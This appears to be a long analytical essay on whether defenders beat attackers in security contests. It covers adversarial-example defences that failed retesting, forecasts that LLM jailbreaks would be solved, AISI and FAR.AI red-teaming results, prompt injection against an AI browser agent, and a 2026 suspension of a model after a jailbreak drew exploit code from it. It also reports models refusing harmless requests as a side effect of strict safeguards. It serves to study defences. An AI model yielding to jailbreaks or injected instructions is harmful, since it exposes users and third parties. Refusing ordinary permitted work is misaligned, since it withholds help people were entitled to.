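N is the number of flaws in the program, A is the number the attacker can find and D is the number the defender can find. S is the number that the attacker can expect to find and the defender to miss. If the program has ten flaws and the two sides are equally good at finding them, the results are:

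| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws only the attacker has found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

Better tools help the attacker at first, because the two sides are mostly finding different flaws. Once the tools find more than half the flaws, further improvements help the defender, who misses fewer that the attacker could exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a land invasion. A small defending army leaves gaps in its line, and the attacker can concentrate on one of them, but a large enough army can cover the whole line.

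Mozilla's forecast that defenders will win implies that Firefox is near the bottom of this table. That may be right, but the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defenders to have a decisive advantage only if they find flaws faster than developers create them. The model also assumes that attackers and defenders search independently. If they use similar AI tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the table suggests.

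The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but in practice someone still has to repair it. Two papers from October 2026 include this step. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives an example in which attackers exploit an expected total of 34 flaws before the defenders bring the problem under control. When AI doubles the capability of both sides, the expected total has no upper limit. The outcome in this model depends on whichever is slower, discovery or repair. Repair becomes six times as fast, but discovery only doubles in speed and can no longer keep up with the attackers.

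*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) offers a more hopeful model. The outcome depends on the discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate, so a defender can make up for slow discovery with fast repairs. When this product reaches a quarter of a threshold, the attacker succeeds half the time, and at the threshold, searching for flaws is no longer worthwhile for the attacker. The threshold rises as searching takes fewer resources, so AI can raise the standard that defenders have to meet while also helping them meet it. The two models differ on whether speed at one task can make up for slowness at the other, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out repair time. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

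Contests provide some evidence. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 61 per cent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked each other's computers while defending their own. When defenders got credit only if they also kept their services running, there was no statistically significant difference between attack and defence. These results are over a year old, and contests leave out the delays in installing repairs that occur in practice, such as a hospital needing two months.

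Defenders have a structural advantage too. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out that an attacker usually has to complete several steps, and defenders may notice any of them. If an attack takes five steps and each carries a 20 per cent risk of detection, only about a third of attacks will go unnoticed.

In the older cases, new technology sometimes helped defenders and sometimes helped attackers. Progress in AI made CAPTCHAs ineffective, while cheap microchips helped banks much more than they helped people who copied cards. Car electronics made the immobiliser possible, but later gave thieves new ways to start a car. A forecaster would have to ask which technology is improving and whether the defence depends on attackers not having it.

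### Scoring the eleven cases

The table scores the four long-running problems and the seven more successful cases on the six questions, based on conditions when the main defences were spreading. Under "one party in control", "partly" usually means that each owner can protect their own part of the system but nobody controls the whole.

| Case | Separable by construction | Fixer bears the cost | Retrying is costly | One party in control | Few false positives | Progress favours defence |
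|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Malware | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| CAPTCHAs | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Advertising fraud | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Telephone tones | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SQL injection | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Android memory flaws | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
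| Cloned phones | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfeit cards | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Phishing of Google's staff | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Starting cars without a key | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Many of these scores are debatable. Malware gets a "partly" for separation because a locked-down phone keeps most of it out, while an ordinary PC has to let its owner install almost anything. Spam and advertising fraud get a "no" because sender checks and ads.txt each stop only one kind of deception, and neither can establish whether a message is wanted or a click is genuine.

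All seven solved problems have separation by construction, and none of the long-running ones do. False positives also divide the two groups perfectly, but this is hardly separate evidence, since a defence that doesn't try to recognise attackers will rarely mistake a customer for one. The other four questions divide the groups less well. Attackers could easily retry in four of the seven solved cases, and whoever could fix the problem clearly bore the harm from it in only three. One party was fully in control in three of the seven and in none of the long-running problems, which is only suggestive.

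Some cases fit badly. Websites suffered from automated sign-ups and could freely change their own sign-up pages, yet CAPTCHAs failed. Car makers had little reason of their own to fit immobilisers, but car theft fell a long way. Spam is the most awkward case, because most people's inboxes are still usable even though it has no clear "yes" in any column. Spam filters benefited from a high base rate, junk folders and a few large email providers willing to pay for constant updates. So detection can contain a problem, at least when somebody keeps paying for it and mistakes are easy to correct.

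The table's phishing entry covers only Google's staff, who had to use security keys. If it covered everyone, phishing would still get a "yes" for separation but would belong with the long-running problems. So the questions about cost and control still matter, even though they divide the table less neatly.

### How much can eleven cases show?

The table isn't a fair test of separation, even though seven "yes" scores assigned at random among the eleven cases would have only a 1 in 330 chance of all landing on the seven successes. Those successes were chosen as cases in which somebody had changed a system so that an attack stopped working, or nearly so, which is close to the definition of separation. A success achieved by patient detection was therefore unlikely to be included. Anyone filling in the table also knows how each case ended, and could easily turn a doubtful "partly" into a "yes"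 without noticing.

A better test would be to have people score a set of current problems, without discussing their prospects, and compare the scores with the outcomes ten years later. It would count against the importance of separation if defenders had eradicated several problems by detection alone, or if attackers had learned to directly defeat several widely adopted fixes by construction, as some car thieves did with badly designed immobilisers.

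How the problems are named may also explain part of the pattern. "Spam", "malware" and "advertising fraud" each cover everything a large group of criminals does, while "telephone tones" and "SQL injection" refer to single techniques. If the successful cases were named as broadly, the list would include telephone fraud, payment fraud, phishing and car theft, and of these only car theft is well below its old level. Some techniques within the long-running problems have also almost died out, such as boot-sector viruses and attacks on Flash. The six questions are therefore better for forecasting whether defenders can shut off a particular technique than whether the people using it will stop doing harm.

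## Why are forecasters too confident about adversarial problems?

A forecaster may know which kinds of problem are hard and still misjudge how well a particular defence is working. The best-documented misjudgements come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make an AI model get them wrong. For example, a few changes to a photograph of a horse may be too faint for a person to notice but still make an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, label it a frog. Researchers described the effect in 2013 and have since published hundreds of classifiers designed to resist it, with figures for how well each one works. Other researchers have rechecked some of those figures.

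### Testing against yesterday's attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, retested defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. They left out two that came with mathematical proofs and one that assumed the attacker would not know how it worked. Of the remaining nine, six failed completely and a seventh failed partly.

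The usual test attack calculates which change to each pixel would most increase the classifier's error, makes a tiny change in that direction, and repeats. Seven of the defences, some on purpose and some by accident, made this calculation give useless answers, so the attack failed and the defences seemed to work. But pictures that fooled the classifiers still existed, and Athalye and his co-authors found them by searching differently.

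The other two defences used adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier to name altered pictures correctly. The better one got only 47 per cent of altered pictures right on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. An ordinary classifier gets about 95 per cent of the unaltered pictures right.

Researchers took the criticism seriously. In 2017 almost nobody tested a new defence with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed around that particular defence. By 2020 nearly everybody did, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues picked 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all 13. Most gave no more protection than the same classifier without the defence. They chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so this isn't a failure rate for defences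 in general, though they reported every defence they had chosen.

The mistake was often simple. The inventors of a defence tested it with an attack that had beaten someone else's earlier defence, without working out how to adapt the attack to their own. Tramèr and colleagues did better without new techniques. Planners can't list tricks that nobody has invented yet, but the inventors of these defences had missed tricks that were already in the literature.

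Researchers can become too confident in a defence because it passes an old checklist. Athalye and colleagues described five signs that a defence was merely confusing the attack used to test it, and said that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had since begun to wrongly treat the absence of those signs as proof that a defence was sound.

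Weak tests do more damage when journals publish only successes. Suppose 100 teams each invent a defence, and ten of the defences work. A weak test passes those ten, but it also passes 30 of the 90 that don't work. If journals publish only the 40 that pass, three quarters of the published defences don't work, even though every paper reports its test accurately.

The pattern has carried over to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

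### Trends that start too early

A forecaster who extrapolates from a series of such results repeats the mistake with each one. In this invented example, a company tests each yearly version of a filter on the day of release, and an outsider tests it again a year later, after attackers have had time to study it.

| Version | Attacks that succeed at release | Attacks that succeed a year later |
|---|---|---|
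| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 10% | 54% |
| 4 | 5% | 51% |

The company's figures halve each year, so extending them gives a forecast that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks will succeed against version 7, while extending the outsider's figures gives 42 per cent. Both sets are accurate, and the company has improved its product, but only the outsider's figures describe what customers experience for most of the year. Palant's spam filter declined in this way.

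Forecasters can also extend the wrong trend. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, people working on AI safety had often assumed that models would become hard to fool as they became more capable. FAR.AI's researchers had tested this on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. They trained an opponent with less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it beat KataGo in 97 per cent of their games. Go looked like a favourable case for the assumption, since Go programs are built to beat opponents. One game can't settle the matter, and greater capability often does help, as the essay notes. But a program's results against ordinary opponents may be a poor predictor of how it will do against one trained to beat it.

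Classifiers have slowly become harder to fool. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same four attacks against every defended classifier. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised its record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. That is about 28 points above the 47 per cent that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018, although the two tests differ somewhat. An attack tailored to a particular defence can succeed where a fixed set fails, so 75.28 per cent is best read as an upper bound.

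The gain in robustness also comes with more mistakes on ordinary pictures, which papers seldom mention. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended classifiers with ordinary ones. The classifier that holds the robustness record, still 75.28 per cent in July 2026, correctly names 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary classifier names 99.5 per cent. Someone who switched to the defended one would go from about one mistake in 200 ordinary pictures to about one in 16. Part of this gap comes from differences in the underlying models, and it shrinks when Bunzel compares similar ones. Still, a forecaster who sees only the rising robustness score may expect people to adopt a defence that they would refuse in practice.

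### Plans, sales and second definitions

The planning fallacy is hard to separate from these errors, because it makes projects late whether or not they have an opponent. Gates's two-year deadline for spam is consistent with it. It would be more informative to compare forecasts by people who were building a solution with forecasts by people who were only watching. The blue-box seller of 1971, who had no project to deliver, may have forecast AT&T's change better than its own engineers did, but that is a single, doubtful case.

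Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) show in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* how much a forecast can depend on the method used to make it. They trained many classifiers of different sizes on CIFAR-10, measured how slowly the scores rose, and extended the curve. They estimated that current methods would need about 10³⁰ calculations to match people, which would take 25,000 of the fastest chips then available about 3,000 years. An optimistic planner in 2024 who just listed the remaining work might have said "a larger model and more training pictures", which sounds like a year or two of work. The 3,000-year estimate applies only to current methods, and better ones could shorten it a great deal.

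Many of the confident forecasters in this history also had something to sell. But commercial interests can favour pessimism too, as Symantec's verdict on antivirus and the largest estimates of advertising fraud suggest. FAR.AI's essay is pessimistic about robustness and recommends research that FAR.AI does.

Self-interest also explains the adversarial-examples record rather poorly. Academics do gain from publishing a defence that works, but all 13 teams whose defences were broken in 2020 had released their code or shared it on request, which people hiding a weakness would be unlikely to do. Twelve of the teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply. They seem to have believed their own results. Commercial interest may have more effect on which sincere forecasts reach the newspapers, since a company with a product to launch will publicise its optimists.

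Changing the meaning of "solved" is a different kind of error because it distorts how a forecast is graded, not the forecast itself. If people wait for the results before deciding whether "solved" means eradication or containment, as they could with Gates's forecast, they can judge the forecast either right or wrong.

Sometimes there is a good reason to revise the definition of success. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best classifier, and the changes misled the people too. From this small study, they estimated that people would get only about 90 per cent of altered pictures right, because the original label no longer fits the rest. A classifier that scores 73.71 per cent is therefore only about 16 points below human performance, though it is 26 points below a perfect score. They want future tests to leave out pictures whose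 label no longer fits. That is sensible, but it would raise every score without improving any classifier, so a forecast made under the old test should still be judged by that test.

FAR.AI's essay states in advance that it will count robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. The definition allows smaller failures, such as a trickster always getting 10 per cent more than he should in a trade. Although this bar is low, the essay gives only a 20 per cent chance that the problem will be solved before AI transforms society, with a 45 per cent chance that it will be solved afterwards and a 35 per cent chance that it never will be. The word "practically" leaves some room for argument, and nobody will ever be able to confirm "never".

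### What did forecasters expect of robustness?

Few people have made numerical forecasts about an adversarial problem under someone else's rules. One group did so in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool across the four years. The forecasters gave full probability distributions, so both their central guesses and their stated uncertainty could count for or against them.

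| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | Specialist knowledge, multiple choice | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | Resistance to adversarial examples | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

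Robustness was the only benchmark on which AI did worse than forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI's abilities were advancing quickly while its safety lagged. Others have since repeated the point.

One small miss is weak evidence, however. The robustness result fell inside the range to which the forecasters had given 90 per cent probability, though near the edge, while the results for MATH and MMLU fell outside theirs. Even if forecasters had no bias, a single result would fall below their central guess about half the time. The contrast with the other three benchmarks is also partly luck. The record on MATH jumped from about 7 to 50.3 per cent on the day the forecasts fell due. If the news had come a day later, MATH would also have fallen below its forecast, and robustness would not have stood out.

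There are also doubts about the forecasters. The 60 to 70 participants won an average of about $80 each per benchmark over four years, which is too little to pay for much research. Hypermind's software also limited how wide some of the ranges could be, so a few may have been narrower than the forecasters wanted.

The later years add little evidence. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored only the MATH and MMLU forecasts. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, even though Steinhardt had said publicly that their estimate looked too low. For robustness, other researchers' records give a rough idea of what followed. The best score passed 70.4 per cent during 2023, reaching 70.69 and then 71.07, and was 75.28 by mid-2024. The level that forecasters expected in June 2022 therefore arrived roughly a year late, which is a mild error compared with Gates's and an ordinary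 one for a technical project.

Larger collections of forecasts about AI in general show no consistent bias. Open Philanthropy reports that a 2021 review of 64 resolved questions found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards predicting faster progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters overestimated progress on some benchmarks and underestimated it on others. Steinhardt's contest had only one adversarial question, so any evidence that forecasters are especially overconfident about adversarial problems has to come from the retested defences and the older cases.

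### Forecasts of disaster

People also expected some of these problems to end in disaster. Around 2003, many warned, with reason, that spam would kill email. In the spam law it passed that year, the US Congress cited an estimate that spam had grown from 7 per cent of email in 2001 to more than half, and found that this growth threatened the usefulness of email. In a Pew Internet Project survey, a quarter of email users said spam had led them to use email less.

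When spam grew from 7 per cent of email to half, it went from about 7.5 messages for every 100 legitimate ones to 100, a thirteenfold rise in two years. Another thirteenfold rise would have made spam about 93 per cent of all email by 2005. Spam did stay well above half of all email, so the forecast of volume was not absurd. But it failed as a forecast about email because filters improved and hid most spam from users, and people who had threatened to give up email kept using it.

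Malware has prompted several such alarms. In early 1992, newspapers warned that a virus called Michelangelo would overwrite data on infected computers on 6 March, the artist's birthday. John McAfee, whose company sold antivirus software, suggested that it might have infected as many as five million machines. Later reports estimated that it damaged 10,000 to 20,000. In 2009, the press speculated that the internet would break down on 1 April, when the Conficker worm was due to change how it received instructions. No breakdown followed, but Conficker remained on millions of computers for years. The 2004 warning that click fraud threatened Google's business model was not borne out either.

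These warnings can't quite be graded fairly as ordinary forecasts, because a warning can prevent what it predicts. Many people scanned their computers before 6 March 1992 and removed Michelangelo in time. Email providers spent heavily on filters partly because they feared losing users. Nobody can say how much damage there would have been if everyone had ignored the warnings, but in Michelangelo's case the gap between five million and 20,000 is too wide for last-minute scanning to explain most of it.

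Forecasters who predict victory and those who predict ruin often make the same mistake of assuming that only one side will adapt. Graham expected spammers to give up once filters recognised their messages, and underrated what they would try next. People who expected spam to kill email assumed it would keep growing, and underrated the filters. When both sides keep adapting, a long and expensive stalemate is more likely, but predicting one attracts less attention.

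Contests over single techniques do sometimes end, though. AT&T's new signalling made the blue box useless, and CAPTCHAs lost the ability to tell people from programs. For each of the broad problems of spam, malware and advertising fraud, forecasters have predicted both final victory and final defeat for defenders, and neither has happened so far. Forecasters therefore probably overrate the chance of either outcome for broad problems, but three cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and these three are famous partly because they never ended.

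### Which forecasts do people remember?

Gates's forecast is famous because he was famous and it failed. Kephart, White and their colleagues forecast in 1997 that computer viruses would coexist with us forever. That has held up for nearly thirty years, but hardly anyone quotes it. The inventors of the CAPTCHA expected programs to pass their test eventually. Ritchie and Menard correctly forecast that separate signalling would take over the telephone network. A list of notorious predictions might well include Jim Allchin, for a forecast he never made, but it would leave out these three groups, who knew their subjects and forecast rather well.

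Selective memory can distort experts' track records. Suppose experts make 100 forecasts and 70 come true. If people remember one in three of the failures but only one in 35 of the successes, they will remember ten failures and two successes. Anyone relying on memory would then conclude that experts are wrong five times out of six, when they are actually wrong three times in ten. Selection can also occur before the outcome is known. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of notable forecasts in which most of those about 2025 overshot, warns that some predictions get noticed more than others. Forecasts that next year will be much like this one seldom get into such collections.

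Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing which claims to check before looking at the results. Athalye and colleagues came close to doing this when they tested every defence at one conference that met their conditions. Seven of the nine failed, which poor memory can't explain. But the inventors of those defences were claiming that something already worked, which is easier to get right than a forecast, and they were describing research prototypes that no company was paid to keep repairing. To test actual forecasts, somebody could score every prediction about spam, viruses and online fraud that one trade magazine printed in 2004, including the dull ones.

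## How have forecasts that AI jailbreaks and misuse will be fixed turned out?

Few forecasts about jailbreaks include a date, so nobody can score a large set of them. The clearest one that does came from a researcher with no product to sell, and its deadline has passed.

### Solved in principle by the end of 2024

In June 2024 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, wrote on Twitter that he expected language model jailbreaks to be solved by the end of the year. He said a new paper by Andy Zou and colleagues had made him willing to say so in public. Their technique, later known as circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal activity as it starts to produce a harmful answer. It was reasonable to be hopeful, because defenders would no longer have to recognise each new attack.

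Pressman (2024), in *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*, turned the forecast into a market on Manifold, where people bet play money. He paraphrased Dalrymple's standard for "solved" as roughly that a developer could offer a model with dangerous abilities over the internet and be reasonably certain that users would not draw those abilities out. The market would resolve "yes" if three well-informed people said publicly before the end of the year that jailbreaks had been solved in principle.

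This forecast was much easier to check than Bill Gates's forecast about spam, because it had a deadline, a definition and judges. But it would be settled by expert opinion rather than by the results of attacks. Pressman, who would choose the judges and might be one himself, held shares that would pay out on a "yes", and so did Dalrymple. When another trader pointed this out, Pressman offered to sell his shares. The words "in principle" also left room for argument. Pressman doubted that companies would adopt a solution immediately, because misbehaving models were doing little damage and users resented strict ones.

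In September Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the circuit-breaking paper, reported that three models remained unbroken in a jailbreaking competition with about 500 registrants. All three used circuit breaking and related techniques. Another trader replied that models from the same family also refused harmless requests, including one for instructions on growing roses. The traders agreed that making a model useless would not count as solving jailbreaks.

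By mid-December the market probability of a "yes" was 4 per cent. Dalrymple's forecast was wrong, since testers kept finding universal jailbreaks in the leading systems throughout 2025. AI companies were spending heavily on safeguards and had strong reason to deploy any solution, so it seems unlikely that one existed but went unused. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 defences in 2025, including circuit breaking, and most of them failed.

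### What the developers expect

Some people expected the problem to shrink without any special defence. Xander Davies, who leads the team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that attacks companies' safeguards to find their weaknesses, recalled in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) that when he entered the field, people thought slightly smarter models might understand a situation well enough to refuse. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models did resist attacks a little better, but differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. Davies credited most of the real progress to companies' investment in particular defences, such as classifiers. He said that people can easily feel they have nearly cracked the problem, but that "we're a long way from cracking it" when attackers are determined.

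Three weeks later OpenAI took a similar view of prompt injection. Soon after the company launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an AI agent that can act for the user, security researchers had shown that a few words hidden in a document could change what the agent did. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes the company's view that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

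OpenAI was more hopeful about containment, expecting that responding quickly to new attacks would keep reducing the risk to users. It had trained an AI attacker that found strategies its human testers had missed. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that such searches catch obvious failures but "don't change the underlying dynamic".

Anthropic made a similar concession about jailbreaks in June 2026. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said it suspected that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible" for any developer, and forecast that somebody would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. By the end of the month it was calling full robustness "probably impossible". Cryptographers have also offered a mathematical argument that filters around a language model will always have holes, according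 to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*.

Dalrymple, not the companies, made the 2024 forecast, so these statements aren't a change of mind. They are probably correct, but they are also convenient for the companies, because if nobody can build a perfect safeguard, a customer or a government can't treat a single jailbreak as proof of carelessness. Only OpenAI's more hopeful claim, that the risk to users will keep falling, could soon turn out to be wrong, and OpenAI attached no number to it.

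### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had a pressing reason to explain itself in June because the US government had just treated one jailbreak as grounds for restricting a model.

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used, because the underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

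At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order that suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The letter did not explain the national security concern, and most of what is public about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic and the press. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that this convinced officials that jailbreaks giving users dangerous hacking abilities were imminent. *Anthropic’s AI models are back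 online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico as reporting that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. When it tested this more thoroughly, all eight other models it named could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. It argued that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would essentially stop all leading developers from releasing new models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process with clear rules.

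The government counted a single working jailbreak as a failure. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and by that standard Fable 5 had not failed. The officials' worry had some basis, since a narrow jailbreak can be the first of several and Anthropic itself expected worse ones in time. But if weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do, withdrawing it removed little risk. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called the White House's standard an "unattainable ideal" in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing*, which goes on to recommend the kind of AI system he favours.

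On 26 June the government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, that stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. This is a good result against one known attack but weak evidence of how well the safeguards will handle a new one. Anthropic says government testers examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

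This also caused more false positives. Anthropic already blocked many requests that it knew were probably harmless, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose every request has a danger score from 0 to 100, anything above 80 is truly harmful, and a certain jailbreak makes requests look 20 points safer than they are. If the classifier blocks only requests that seem to score above 80, a harmful request scoring 85 will look like a 65 and get through. If it blocks everything that seems to score above 50, it will still catch that request. The jailbreak then works only for requests scoring between 50 and 70, none of which are harmful. But the classifier also blocks ordinary users whose requests score between 50 and 80.

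Fable 5 already had a wider margin of this kind than any earlier Anthropic model, and security professionals had complained that it blocked routine defensive work. The new classifier flags even more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic's announcement doesn't say how many more. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests, so most of these users get a weaker answer rather than a refusal. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which it said had a real downside with customers.

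The government restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well as Fable 5, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed the risks of making policy case by case. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a shared scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

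### How long does a jailbreak take?

The best-known evidence of progress is that AISI's experts needed 40 times as long to jailbreak a later leading system as an earlier one. The earlier system took only 10 minutes because the testers could use an attack that was already public, whereas they had to invent one for the later system. Davies said he would have been very happy to hear of such an improvement six months earlier.

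The fortyfold figure compares two systems on one kind of request, biological misuse, which companies defend against better than almost anything else. The same team's other comparisons show that the result depends heavily on what the testers attack.

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
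| One model, for other harmful requests and for biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

So a company can truthfully announce a large improvement on the same day that users post examples of its new model writing something vile. Davies thought this was one reason outsiders find the state of jailbreaking so hard to follow.

Expert time is also a rough measure, as he admitted. It depends on the testers' skill and the tricks they already know, and a novice would need far longer. The AI Security Institute warned that a model's willingness to answer does not show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. But the answers it obtained with universal jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

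If the time needed to develop a universal jailbreak had kept rising fortyfold every six months, the next system would have taken about 280 hours and the one after that more than 11,000. In 2026 AISI needed only about six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from May, also gives about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot.

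Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* summarises the system card for OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, which reports the model's safety tests. AISI broke this model's safeguards too. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to lose none of its skill. OpenAI reproduced those particular attacks and took steps against them before release. OpenAI says it had also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

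These results don't prove that progress has stopped, because AI misuse is harder to block in hacking than in biology. Security staff routinely ask the same questions as criminals, so a strict filter blocks more legitimate work. Attacks have also improved. Davies forecast in December 2025 that attacks would become more complex, and within three months AISI had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation can reduce the hours an expert needs to jailbreak a system even if its safeguards are as strong as before.

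### What does a jailbreak cost?

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of an attack in dollars. The researchers combined 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. They chose 1,000 of these at random and the other 500 with guidance from experts. In mid-July 2026 they tried the attacks on four leading models, using harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one area.

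| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expert guidance made attacks on the two weaker models much more effective. About 6 per cent of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77 per cent of the expert-guided ones. A universal jailbreak of Grok for hacking alone cost an estimated $24.

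The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak, not the cost of one that anyone found. If 3 in every 1,000 random attacks worked, a tester would still see 1,000 failures in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so a run of failures that long can't show that no such attack exists. It shows only that anyone searching in this way would probably have to spend at least $14,000.

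Serious attackers wouldn't search this way, however. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are often the most powerful kind. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has said that their test is not the hardest possible one, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 by either method, while AISI found one in six hours, perhaps against an earlier version of the safeguards. At a hypothetical rate of $500 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $3,000, well below FAR.AI's lower bound for the two strongest models. FAR.AI's ranking of the models is therefore more useful than its dollar figures. Timm and colleagues say that other ways of estimating the cost change the figures but not the ranking.

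FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also makes a claim that resembles a forecast. Under the heading "All of this is fixable", it argues that every weakness its testers found belongs to a known class of attack with a known defence, which other developers already use. Adopting those defences would bring the weaker models up to the level of the stronger ones, but it would not end jailbreaks, and it depends on the companies. Even when defences exist, a newer version of a model is not necessarily safer. Grok 4.5 had none of the 10 universal jailbreaks for biology that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but in each of the other areas it had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

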